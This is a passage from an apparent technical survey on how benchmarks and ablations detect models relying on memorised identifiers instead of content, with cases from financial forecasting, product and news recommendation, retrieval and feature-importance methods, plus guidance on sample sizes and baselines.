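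Numbers can identify a company just as words can. *CAME* (2026), a system that forecasts a company's next-quarter revenue, replaces the company's name with "Entity X" but keeps its exact revenue history, currency and fiscal periods. Few companies share the same series of revenues, so the history can still identify the company. *CAME* therefore describes the masking as a way to reduce obvious clues, not as a guarantee of anonymity.

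### Recognising a company and remembering its returns

A model may recognise a company without remembering how its shares moved on a particular day. Dehkordi and colleagues give three reasons to think that recognition did not produce their commercial models' results. The models' readings of the morning news matched overnight share price moves but did not predict moves after the market opened, and Laya showed the same pattern although it barely recognised the companies. Restoring the names did not improve the predictions of d1-ultra, the model that recognised the most companies. The models' accuracy also fell in the final test period, as did that of the other forecasts.

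The comparison with Laya is the most informative of the three tests. Restoring the names is a weaker test because d1-ultra could already identify most of the companies without them and so had less to gain. Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that none of them measures memory directly, and they plan a further test on news published after the models' release.

A model's failure to identify a company in a masked text does not show that the masking worked. A model that cannot name an airline might still recognise the early months of the Covid pandemic and recall that airline shares fell. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore argue that failure to identify the company proves very little, although a correct identification proves that masking has failed. They set two conditions for valid masking: the model must give the same answer as it would if its training had ended on the date of the text, and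 it must perform better than a baseline. Without the second condition, a poor result could mean either that the model lacks skill or that the masking removed information it needed.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) uses a language model to guess the company, industry and date of each masked text, and sends any text the model identifies to a further step. Texts that pass this check may still trigger a model's recall of events in that industry or year.

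Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, accuracy was 40%.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) keeps the names and tries to measure the bias instead. It estimates how likely the model is to have prior knowledge of each case, then tests whether the model's forecasts track share returns more closely when that likelihood is high. A one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood strengthened the relationship by about 32% of its usual size. This is a sign of look-ahead bias, although companies the model has learned more about may differ in other ways that affect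 how predictable their shares are.

Testing a model only on news published after its training avoids the problem but leaves a short test period. The other solution is to train a separate model for each date, using only text available at that time. Glasserman and Lin considered this computationally infeasible in 2023, but several teams have since trained language models this way.

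## Recommending products and media: when identifiers are legitimate information

A shop's recommender has to predict what customers will choose next, and earlier customers' choices are often better evidence than a product's description. Memorising what goes with each identifier was a shortcut in most of the tests described so far, but it is the standard method for recommender systems.

### What an item's vector learns

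Many recommenders read a user's history in order and predict the next item. In SASRec, a widely used model from 2018, a neural network turns the history into a vector $h$. The score of item *i* is $h \cdot x_i$, which is the association term from the ranking formula, with $x_i$ as the item's memorised vector. The item vectors start out random. In one common training method, the program takes the item *i* that the user chose next and a random item *j* that the user did not choose, and adjusts both:

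$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \eta\,(1-p_i)\,h \qquad\qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j - \eta\,p_j\,h$$

Here $p$ is the item's score converted to a probability, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The chosen item's vector moves towards the history vector, and it moves furthest when the model had assigned the choice a low probability.

Items that appeal to people with similar histories therefore end up with similar vectors, even if their descriptions share no words. If all kinds of people choose an item, its vector moves towards all of their histories and the item scores well for almost everyone, so the vector also reflects popularity and, indirectly, quality.

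Descriptions leave out much of this. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of H&M clothes, whose price and sales volume may influence a shopper but do not appear in the photo. A model can learn their effects from purchases through an ID vector. Or suppose two phone chargers have identical descriptions, but one breaks within a month and gets bad reviews. A model that reads only the descriptions has to score them equally, while an ID-based model can learn that shoppers avoid the bad one.

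### IDs against content in 2023

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches by replacing the ID vectors with the output of a pretrained encoder, a network that converts a title or image into a vector. They kept the rest of the recommender the same. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the user's next item was among the top ten. The content encoders differ slightly between rows.

| | News (titles) | Clothing (photos) | Videos (cover images) |
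|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tower model, IDs | 3.58 | 4.93 | 1.14 |
| Two-tower model, content | 3.07 | 1.87 | 0.57 |
| SASRec, IDs | 17.71 | 6.84 | 3.03 |
| SASRec, content | 18.68 | 7.24 | 3.28 |
| SASRec, popular items only, IDs | 22.00 | 11.15 | 10.04 |
| SASRec, popular items only, content | 21.73 | 11.10 | 9.98 |
| SASRec, new items, IDs | 0.0125 | 0.0115 | 0.0078 |
| SASRec, new items, content | 0.590 | 0.685 | 0.083 |

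IDs scored clearly higher than content with the two-tower model, but slightly lower with SASRec. Among items with at least 200 interactions, IDs were very slightly ahead. For new items, the ID-based scores are exactly what a random order would give. In the news catalogue of about 80,000 items, for example, a random order would put a given item in the top ten 0.0125% of the time.

Content did this well only when Yuan and colleagues trained the encoder together with the recommender, which could take more than 100 times as much computation. With a frozen text encoder, the news score was 13.93, or 16.66 with extra layers on top. Joint training also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the encoder may treat titles as labels and memorise their popularity.

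Content features did less well on a much larger catalogue. In *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs*, Singh, Vu and colleagues (2023) at Google replaced the video IDs in a YouTube ranking model with frozen vectors describing each video's images and sound. The model became worse at predicting clicks, and they suggested this was because it had relied on what it memorised about individual videos. To test this, they gave the content version 1.5 to 2 times as many layers, and it overtook the ID version. That fits their explanation, but extra layers could also help a model interpret content, so the experiment does not show that lost memorisation caused the drop.

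### Semantic IDs

Adding layers increases the computation needed to run a model, so Singh and colleagues used *semantic IDs*, which are short sequences of codes computed from an item's content. A program searches a list of 2,048 reference vectors for the one closest to the video's content vector, records its number, and subtracts that reference vector from the content vector. It repeats the process on the remainder with a new list each round, producing eight codes after eight rounds.

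The early codes describe a video broadly, and the later ones come close to identifying it. Typically, 150,000 to 450,000 videos share the same first code, but only one to five share the same first three. The ranking model learns vectors for groups of codes, so it can learn about broad topics from short groups and particular videos from longer ones. With large enough tables, semantic IDs predicted clicks better than random IDs, including for videos introduced that day.

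Semantic IDs have since spread to Kuaishou and Meta, according to the tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026). Their main benefit may not show up in an average score. In an online experiment described in *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), the headline measures stayed about the same, but the system recommended more newly published items.

Semantic IDs, however, can reflect more than an item's content. YouTube now also recommends videos using a language model that generates their semantic IDs. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) describe how they train these IDs to be similar for videos that people watch together, so the IDs also contain information about viewers' behaviour. Semantic IDs are also partly arbitrary. In *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026), rewording an item's description changed its exact ID in 38.4% of cases, even though the new wording still retrieved the right item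 first 99.57% of the time. Replacing random IDs with semantic ones therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effect of identity from the effect of content.

### Where the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

According to *PLUM*, large tables of item IDs are still the dominant approach in industry. In research, IDs and text now perform similarly enough that which does better depends on the metric and the dataset. *Understanding ID-Text Complementarity in Sequential Recommendation* (Collins, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared them on four datasets with the same kind of network. Text found the next item in the top ten more often on all four, including toys, where it did so for 9.9% of users and IDs for 8.8%. But IDs had the higher nDCG@10 on toys (0.055 compared with 0.049) and on beauty products, which means they ranked the right item nearer the top when they found it.

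Adding the scores of separately trained ID and text models worked better than either model alone, reaching 10.6% on toys. Yuan and colleagues had found that combining IDs and content in one model lowered accuracy, so separate training may matter. Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with IDs, though. On beauty products, at least one of the ID and text models was right for 12.2% of users, and a pair of text models with different encoders matched that figure.

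Whether IDs add anything to text also depends on the network between the text encoder and the recommender. *What Matters in LLM-Based Feature Extractor for Recommender?* (2025) found that IDs helped when this network was a simple linear layer and were largely redundant when it was more flexible. Catalogue size matters too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Recommendation Retrievers Need Verifiers* that codes derived from content were enough to tell items apart in shops with a few thousand products, but item-specific codes became useful in music catalogues of 0.6 to 5.4 million tracks.

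Other ablations leave some doubt about how much recommenders use the content they receive alongside IDs. *Does Multimodality Improve Recommender Systems as Expected?* (2025) removed text, images or both from published models, and the full versions did not consistently do better. *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (2025) replaced image features with random numbers and concluded that real content helps, although the difference was relatively small for one model.

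*How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what each approach is good at. It compares SASRec, which uses item IDs, with TIGER, which generates semantic IDs. It calls a test case memorisable if somebody in the training data went directly from the user's latest item to the correct next one. "Generalisation" covers cases that a model could infer by combining other observed sequences. The table gives nDCG@10 for four of the paper's seven datasets. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of SASRec's total score that comes from memorisable cases.

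| Dataset | Memorisable cases | SASRec / TIGER, memorisable | SASRec / TIGER, generalisation | Share of SASRec's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports products | 5.1% | 0.282 / 0.166 | 0.013 / 0.018 | 57% |
| Office products | 4.4% | 0.241 / 0.272 | 0.010 / 0.015 | 56% |
| Yelp | 4.2% | 0.249 / 0.140 | 0.023 / 0.021 | 33% |
| Steam games | 37.4% | 0.386 / 0.389 | 0.013 / 0.016 | 95% |

Item IDs usually do better on memorisable cases and semantic IDs on the rest, with exceptions such as office products and Yelp. The last column matters more for interpreting a benchmark. On sports products, 5% of the test cases account for more than half of SASRec's score, and on Steam nearly all of its score comes from cases where copying a known sequence could be enough to get the right answer.

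TIGER's advantage on the other cases also comes partly from memory. Even when two items never followed each other in training, items with the same first codes often did, and the model can reuse that pattern. When Ding and colleagues used fewer distinct codes, so that more items shared them, generalisation improved by about 10% and memorisation fell by about 8%.

### One-hop memorisation in language models

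Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation*, found that much of large language models' advantage in recommendation comes from *one-hop memorisation*, rather than from the product knowledge that researchers hoped would help. In one-hop memorisation, a model recommends items that came directly after one of the user's items in somebody's training sequence. For example, if earlier customers bought a football and then a football shirt, the model recommends the shirt to other people who bought the football.

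For each user, Kim and colleagues listed up to 50 items that had most often come directly after any item in the user's history. A 4-billion-parameter language model took more of its top five recommendations from this list than TIGER did. Kim and colleagues attribute the "vast majority" of the language model's gains over earlier generative recommenders to users whose next item was on the list. The relative gain over TIGER was larger for these users in five of six settings, though the researchers give no single percentage for their share of the gains.

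A high overlap with the list doesn't prove copying, because a model that used knowledge of football would also recommend the shirt. But a lookup table with no language model does nearly as well. The better of two simple rules, which recommended items that people often bought close together, reached 90% to 97% of the language model's Recall@10 on the three main datasets and beat TIGER on all three.

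To broaden what the model learns, Kim and colleagues also trained it to name each item's neighbours, which were either items that customers often bought within five steps of it or items with similar descriptions. This raised Recall@5 by 21% on average. The gain was 16% for users whose next item was on the one-hop list and 40% for the others. On sports products, the gains were 17% and 50%. These gains are relative, so the larger percentage may still mean fewer additional correct recommendations if the second group started from a much lower score. On Yelp, the overall score rose only from 0.0490 to 0.0496.

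Direct successors are still useful evidence. When Kim and colleagues left them out of the purchase-based neighbours, Recall@10 on toys fell from 0.110 to 0.102. The training works by adding other relations to the memorised ones rather than replacing them.

### Popular headlines

Memorised popularity is more of a problem in news, where readers need recent and varied articles. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on about 20 million browsing sessions from the Japanese service Nikkei Online. For each of 193,815 headlines, the model generated the title of the article to read next. It produced only 20,689 different titles, compared with 101,026 among the articles that readers most often opened next. One partly garbled version of a popular headline appeared 25,840 times (13% of prompts).

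Titles that readers had opened more often were more likely to reappear word for word, but the correlation was moderate (about 0.3). The model also gave only its single most likely title, which favours popular answers even without memorisation. Training on data with no repeated target titles nearly doubled the variety of its predictions, but correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. That training set was also a hundredth of the original size, so the experiment does not show how much of either change came from removing the repetition.

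### What the benchmark claims to measure

Suppose a recommender keeps 98% of its score when it receives only item IDs. This is a serious fault if the benchmark is presented as a test of matching descriptions to needs or handling new items, but not if it is presented only as a test of predicting choices within a fixed catalogue.

The best defence of IDs is that the model has to predict people's choices, and an ID vector summarises direct evidence about those choices. It can reflect a charger's reliability or a song's appeal, which no description states. Removing the IDs would then discard relevant evidence, and a lower content-only score would not show that the remaining model understood the task better. The same defence applies to a drug model that a laboratory uses within a panel it has already tested. It would also apply to AgentSelect's Part I, with its 231 recurring language models, if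 the aim were only to predict their published rankings.

The argument against IDs is that few real catalogues stay fixed, and that an ID vector captures what people chose but not why. Past choices also depend on what the shop displayed, so an item may be popular partly because it was recommended earlier. A model that reproduces these choices can score well on old data while never recommending new items. The ordinary score may not reveal this problem. Yuan and colleagues had so few rarely seen items in their original test data that they had to collect another month of data to test how the models handled them.

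## How the ablation designs compare

The seven cases test for identifier shortcuts in different ways and answer different questions. The table shows one main experiment from each case, including the GradleFixer experiment for tools and Wang and Song's test with celebrities for names in text.

| Case | What the researchers removed | What they put in its place | Did they retrain the model? | Were the test entities new? | Question the design answers |
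|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommendation | IDs, text, or parts of either | Nothing | Apparently | Whole agents mostly, their models and tools mostly not | How well can a recommender do with each kind of input alone? |
| Drug synergy | Drug chemistry and gene activity | One-hot codes | Yes | Only in the stricter splits | Is identity enough to reach the published score? |
| Protein–ligand binding | Each entity's own structure or sequence | Another entity's | Presumably | No | Does the score depend on correct descriptions? |
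| Tool use | Tool names and keywords in descriptions | Labels such as tool_A, and masks | No | Yes, the agent had not trained on these tools | Does the agent need the names or the descriptions? |
| Option choice | The usual pairing of name and description | Another option's name | No | Mostly not | Which does the model follow when they disagree? |
| Names in text | A celebrity's name | A synthetic name | No | No, the models knew most of the celebrities | Does a famous name produce labels that the text doesn't support? |
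| Product and media recommendation | Item IDs | Titles or images | Yes | Only in a separate test | Can content replace memorised IDs? |

Anyone designing a new ablation has to make the same choices, starting with what counts as an identifier.

### Listing the inputs that reveal identity

ID numbers are easy to find and remove, but names, web addresses, file names, rare words and exact sequences of numbers can identify an entity just as well. A query may also share whole sentences with the right answer, so a model can match the two by their shared text alone.

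Ampel and Samtani (2026) checked for several of these clues in *HackerSignal*. In their benchmark, a retriever is given a text about a software security flaw, such as an advisory or attack code, and must find the right entry among 340,536 official descriptions. Each entry has its own CVE number, and 24.8% of the 1,990 test queries contain the right answer's number. Deleting the numbers changed MRR by at most 0.004 for any of the six retrievers. The number helps a retriever only if the description also contains it, and many of these queries may match on their wording without it. Deleting web addresses, version numbers or standard phrases, or all of these together with the CVE numbers, changed MRR by at most 0.024.

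Copied text mattered far more. In the test, 46.1% of the queries share at least 100 consecutive characters with the correct description, partly because some advisory services republish the official text. BM25, which matches words, had an MRR of 0.942 on these queries and 0.373 on the others. When Ampel and Samtani removed every shared passage of 30 or more characters from the queries, BM25's MRR on the whole test fell from 0.636 to 0.321.

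They call this result a diagnostic bound, because removing the shared passages requires knowing the right answer. The result probably also exaggerates the role of copying, because a shared passage of 30 characters may be the name and version of the affected product, which a retriever ought to use.

Copied text also affects which retriever looks best. On the full test, a general text retriever (0.714) and a hybrid of BM25 and another text retriever (0.711) score almost the same. On the queries without long copied passages, the general retriever scores 0.541 and the hybrid scores 0.480.

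An unseen-entity split would not have revealed any of this. Ampel and Samtani made one in which no flaw appears in both the training and the test data, and BM25 scored slightly higher on it (0.660). BM25 doesn't train on labelled examples, so keeping the test flaws out of the training data didn't put it at a disadvantage, and the copied passages remained.

Properties of a file can also reveal the answer. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, asked language models which of seven encryption methods had produced a file. The models were right 71.7% of the time when they had the file's metadata, which could include a name such as AES-256-CBC_1kb.bin, and 30.8% of the time without it. Renaming the files would not remove every clue, because some methods encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, which leaves traces in the file's length.

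The designer can check the list by training a small classifier to predict the entity from each remaining input. If the classifier succeeds, that input can work as an identifier. Most good descriptions will identify the entity in this way. The designer can't remove all such inputs without removing the content, but needs to know which conditions still reveal the entity.

### Choosing a replacement

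The table shows what could happen to a tool called get_weather, and what information each replacement leaves in place.

| Replacement | What the model receives | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Whatever the other inputs reveal |
| Constant token | TOOL, for every tool | Where tools are mentioned and how often |
| Fresh pseudonym | tool_K4 in one example, tool_R9 in the next | Which mentions refer to the same tool within one example |
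| Consistent pseudonym | tool_07 in every example | Which tool it is, across all examples |
| Shuffling | The description of another tool, the same one in every example | Which tool it is, with a false description |
| One-hot code | 0100 in every example | Which tool it is, and nothing else |

Replacing every identifier with a constant token can remove more than the designer intended. For example, "Call get_weather, then pass the result to translate" becomes "Call TOOL, then pass the result to TOOL", which no longer shows which tool comes first. Fresh pseudonyms, reassigned in each example, keep the two tools distinct but are not useful to memorise, so they are the better choice for a content-only condition in running text. When only the type of entity matters, a type label such as PERSON keeps that information and removes the rest.

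A consistent pseudonym works like a one-hot code if the model trains on it, because the model can learn, for example, that tool_07 is usually right for travel requests. If tool_07 first appears in the test, it is only a meaningless label to the model.

Shuffled features and one-hot codes both preserve identity but remove true content. Shuffled features keep the original format, so the same network can process them, which was not always possible with one-hot codes for drugs. But shuffled features can mislead a model, because two drugs that behave differently may be assigned similar structures.

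Shuffling preserves identity only if each entity keeps the same false features throughout. Çandır and colleagues describe permuting the features "across samples", which could also mean that a drug received different features in every example. In that case the features could not have identified the drugs, and the model's score should have fallen sharply. It stayed close to the one-hot score, so each drug probably kept one set of false features.

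### Retraining or changing only the test data

If researchers remove an input only from the test data, the model's score may fall because the model was never trained on examples without that input, even if the missing information was unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested methods that estimate which pixels matter to an image classifier, using a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR replaces the supposedly important pixels with an average colour in both the training and test images, then trains a new model from scratch. As a control, they also replaced 90% of the pixels at random. A model trained on ordinary images fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5% on the altered ones, but models trained on altered images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels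 therefore held most of the information, and the drop to 0.5% came mainly from the unfamiliar input.

The same problem appeared in an experiment on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Removing the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones, quickly lowered accuracy when the model was not retrained. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the informative features started being removed. This is probably because all 16 features contained some shared noise, and the original model had used the uninformative ones to cancel it. Removing them disrupted that cancellation, but a retrained model could cancel the noise using the remaining features.

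The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model, a limitation Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a recommender relies entirely on IDs. A new version trained without them might learn to use the descriptions and score just as well. This would show that the descriptions are sufficient, but not that the original model ignored them.

Retraining suits questions about a benchmark, such as whether any model of this kind can score well from IDs alone. Changing only the test data is better for studying a particular model that somebody plans to use, and it is usually the only option with a commercial language model. A model trained on text and IDs together would probably have lost much more than 2.3% of its score if the text had been removed only at test time, so Shi and colleagues seem to have retrained for each row of their ablation.

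Researchers can also train a single model on examples with randomly missing inputs, so that it has seen such gaps before the test. This avoids training a separate model for each condition. But the model also learns to predict without each input, so it may rely less on identifiers than the model the researchers wanted to study.

Retraining does not solve the problem of redundancy. Hooker and colleagues point out that accuracy may stay the same until the last of several redundant features is gone, and they recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop. For identifiers, a designer could remove the ID number, then the name as well, then the distinctive words in the description. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) criticises ROAR on other grounds, reporting a persistent "blurriness bias". That criticism concerns the ranking of image-explanation methods and has no obvious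 counterpart when a researcher removes a whole ID field.

### Permuting features at test time

One version of shuffling needs no retraining. The researcher trains a model on unaltered data, then shuffles one feature's values across the test examples and measures how much worse the predictions become. This is a popular way to estimate a feature's importance because it takes little compute and works with any model.

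*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) warns against permuting features that depend on each other. An earlier version, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Permuting pregnancy creates pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate its predictions for them because the data contains no such cases. (The first author of both versions is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker, who led the work on ROAR.)

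Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on artificial data with known answers. Five of the ten features had the same influence on the outcome, so they should have ranked equally, but two of the five were strongly correlated with each other. In random forests and neural networks, permutation ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with 20% more influence. This did not happen in linear models.

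Identifiers and descriptions are an extreme case of dependent features, because each ID almost always appears with the same description. If a researcher permutes descriptions only in the test, tool 7's ID might appear with tool 3's description, a combination that never occurred in training. The score will probably fall, but some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar combination. Permuting before training avoids this because the model learns the new combinations. The conflict test for option names deliberately creates unfamiliar combinations.

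Hooker and Mentch instead recommend dropping the feature and retraining, permuting it and retraining, or permuting it only in ways that fit the other features. These methods agreed with each other in the simulations, but they underestimated the influence of the two correlated features because each could partly substitute for the other. Hooker and Mentch's most reliable check was to remove both features together and retrain. Likewise, a test of whether a tool's identity matters has to remove its ID and name together.

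Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, developed methods for permuting features within limits. One of their methods converts the data to a common scale, predicts a feature from all the others, and permutes only the part that the prediction missed. This keeps the permuted examples close to real ones.

Permuting descriptions among examples that share an ID would not work, because every example with the same ID has the same description. A researcher could instead run a rougher test by swapping descriptions only between similar tools, such as two weather services. This would show whether the model uses details beyond the general category.

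### Setting the floors

An ablated score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model could score with very little information. The simplest floor is chance. In the encryption test of Ibrahim and Salama, the models without metadata kept 43% of their original accuracy (30.8 out of 71.7). But guessing among seven methods would give 14.3%, and the models kept only 29% of their advantage over guessing:

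$$\frac{30.8-14.3}{71.7-14.3} = 0.29$$

The popularity floor, the score of a popularity-only ranker, depends on what the researcher counts. In AgentSelect, the 231 language models in Part I recur so often that they dominate a count of whole agents. When Shi and colleagues instead measured popularity by the models and tools inside each agent, popularity was spread much more evenly, and the top 10% of agents accounted for only 22.8% of it.

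A query-only floor is the score of a model that receives the query but no descriptions. With a fixed catalogue, this model is the same as an identifier-only model, because the labels it chooses between are identifiers. One example is the classifier that picked tools from the wording of past requests, which did better than methods that read the descriptions. If each data point pairs two entities, such as a drug and a protein, the equivalent model receives only one of them. For multiple-choice tests, a model that reads the options but not the query is also worth running.

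Every floor needs recalculating for each split, using only training data. When a test contains only new entities, the popularity floor drops to chance, so a model that scores 20% on it may have learned more than one that scores 40% on familiar entities.

It also helps to know how much information is left after a removal. Ibrahim and Salama also trained a conventional classifier on measurements from encrypted files, and it reached 69.2%, compared with the language models' 30.8%. This indicates that encrypted files contain usable clues and that the language models' low score was not inevitable. The gap is only a rough guide, because the two results come from different sets of files and different kinds of input.

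### How many test items are enough

An ablation often changes the score by about one percentage point, and many benchmarks have too few items to detect a difference that small. The full and ablated models answer the same items, so a paired test can compare them using only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

Suppose 10% of items change outcome and the full model is one point better. Then 5.5% of items are right only with the full model and 4.5% only with the ablated one. Score each item +1 if only the full model gets it right, −1 if only the ablated model does, and 0 otherwise. If *p* is the share of items that change and *d* is the difference in accuracy, these scores have an average of *d* and a variance of $p-d^2$. The number of items needed is approximately

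$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of size $d$ four times out of five. With $p = 0.10$ and $d = 0.01$, the formula gives about 7,800 items. The table shows how this number changes.

| Items that change outcome | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 5-point difference |
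|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |

Pairing, where both models answer the same items, greatly reduces the number of items needed to detect a difference. If the two models answered different items and each scored about 80%, detecting a one-point difference would take about 25,500 items per model.

*RouteRec* ran its ablation on 500 users. If 10% of them changed outcome between model versions, the ablation could reliably detect only differences of about four percentage points or more. The full model had a hit rate of 0.215 and the best ablated version had 0.223, a difference of 0.8 points, or four users.

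For scores such as MRR and nDCG, which allow partial credit, researchers can use a paired bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the original items, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the two models on it. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences as an interval. With 10,000 resampled test sets from 1,990 queries, Ampel and Samtani found a difference of 0.003 between their two best retrievers, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.019. At that level of variation, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take roughly 10,000 queries. An ablation might need fewer, because two versions of one model usually differ on fewer items than two separate retrievers do.

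If the design involves retraining, each condition needs several runs, because adding test items does not reduce the variation between training runs. The report should include the spread across runs. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every condition.

### Grouping errors by entity

The formula assumes that items are independent, which is rarely true when entities recur. If one tool has a vague description, removing its ID may cause the model to fail on every request for that tool. Because these failures share a cause, a hundred of them are closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

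When every entity has *m* items and the paired scores of items with the same entity have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of items is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 7,800 requests spread evenly over 100 tools, each tool has 78. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between requests for the same tool would make the 7,800 equivalent to about 1,600 independent requests. Writing more requests for the same tools would help very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 100/0.05, or 2,000. The designer would need about 400 tools or more to detect the one-point difference.

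A bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole entities, with all their items, instead of single items. This is harder when an item involves several entities, as in drug synergy, where each example belongs to two drugs and a cell line. Some drugs also appear far more often than others, so errors on a few common drugs could dominate the average. It is therefore worth also reporting a score in which every drug counts equally. Repeating the experiment with different drugs held out, as Çandır and colleagues did, also helps indicate how much the result depends on which drugs were in the test.

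## What an ablation can and cannot show about a benchmark

An ablation produces only a few scores, but people use them to support four quite different claims. Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A model can solve the benchmark from identifiers | The score of a model trained on identifiers alone, compared with the floors | A low score from one identifier-only model |
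| This particular model relies on identifiers | Changes in its answers when the identifiers or descriptions change | A high score from a separate model trained on identifiers alone |
| This model would fail on new entities | Its score on entities absent from its training data | Most ablations on familiar entities |
| The benchmark measures the intended capability | Checks of the labels, the choice of tasks and what the scores predict | Any ablation by itself |

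A shortcut can solve a benchmark almost perfectly even though some models don't use it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found such a case in a benchmark where a language model has to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. The benchmark's designers had inserted one error into each run. In 311 runs by a text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the faulty step, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right in only 58.8% of the runs, while small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels were right in at least 99.7%.

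To find out which judges used this cue, they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue to the end of the run and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, but the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99. The extra text explains only a little of this, because a classifier that reads one step at a time, and so cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points. But the fine-tuned judges rarely followed the cue to its new position. At most 8.4% of any judge's answers moved to the last step, so a test that counted only those moves would have missed the problem.

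### Four patterns of results

The identifier-only and content-only conditions can each score close to the full model or well below it, which gives four possible patterns.

If a model can score well with either the descriptions or the IDs alone, as in AgentSelect, a high leaderboard rank does not show whether it compares descriptions with requests or has memorised IDs. The ablation also does not show which input the full model uses when it has both.

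If a model given only the identifiers matches the full model's score and a model given only the content does not, the full model must be using the identifiers. It will probably also do badly on new entities, where only the content can help. This is the only ablation result on familiar entities that supports a prediction about unfamiliar ones, and it does so only if the content-only model was trained adequately. The reason for the content-only model's lower score still needs investigating. The descriptions may be poor, or the network may be bad at processing them. The right answers may also depend on something that no description mentions, such as a product's reliability, in which case the identifiers can be legitimate evidence.

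If content is enough for a good score and ID numbers are not, the full model must be using the content for more than telling entities apart, since ID numbers would do that equally well. This holds only if the researchers tested the right identifiers. In AgentSelect, methods that memorised whole agents failed where methods using text succeeded, but methods using the IDs of the models and tools inside those agents did nearly as well as those using text. The content may also contain other shortcuts, such as passages copied into the query.

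If the model needs both inputs, it will lose part of its score on new entities. This result doesn't prove that the benchmark tests how the two inputs fit together, because a trivial pattern can also require both, but it looks like the best result for a benchmark with that aim.

### Why a small drop can hide heavy reliance

In the ranking formula from the first section, the popularity and association terms come from memory, and the matching term depends on the description. A model can rely heavily on the memorised terms and still lose no accuracy when they are removed. Suppose the right entity has one close rival, which it leads by $m$ in the memorised terms and by $c$ in the matching term. The model answers correctly if $m+c$ is positive. Removing the identifiers leaves only $c$, and removing the content leaves only $m$. Swapping the two descriptions reverses the sign of $c$, so the total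 lead becomes $m-c$.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead from memorised terms ($m$) | 4 | 1 |
| Lead from matching ($c$) | 1 | 4 |
| Both inputs | 5, correct | 5, correct |
| Identifiers removed | 1, correct | 4, correct |
| Content removed | 4, correct | 1, correct |
| Descriptions exchanged | 3, follows the identifier | −3, follows the description |

Both models answer correctly whichever input is removed, even though model A gets 80% of its lead from memory and model B gets 20%, because accuracy changes only when a removal changes which entity ranks first. Swapping the descriptions reveals the difference, as the conflict test did for the two versions of Laya.

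Retraining makes a small drop even less informative, because it produces a different model. In the original model, the memorised terms may fit the training answers early on, so the matching term may hardly develop.

Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, studied models that outline polyps and other lesions in medical images using both the image and a short caption that indicates the lesion's size or extent. Training on these captions made the models worse at outlining lesions from the image alone, but training on captions that did not state the extent of the lesion in that image did not. A model retrained on the content alone may therefore use that content better than the original model did.

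### Shortcuts that a weak baseline misses

An identifier-only model is a *partial-input baseline*, a model trained on part of each input to see how much of the task it can do. A low score from such a baseline does not prove that a dataset has no shortcuts, though researchers sometimes treat it as proof. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed two datasets to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*.

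Both are variants of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, makes the second, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one variant, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every example, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A model that receives only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, because the same sentence appears with three different labels, but a model that also receives the premise can find the answer there.

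A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so in the other variant Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determines the label.

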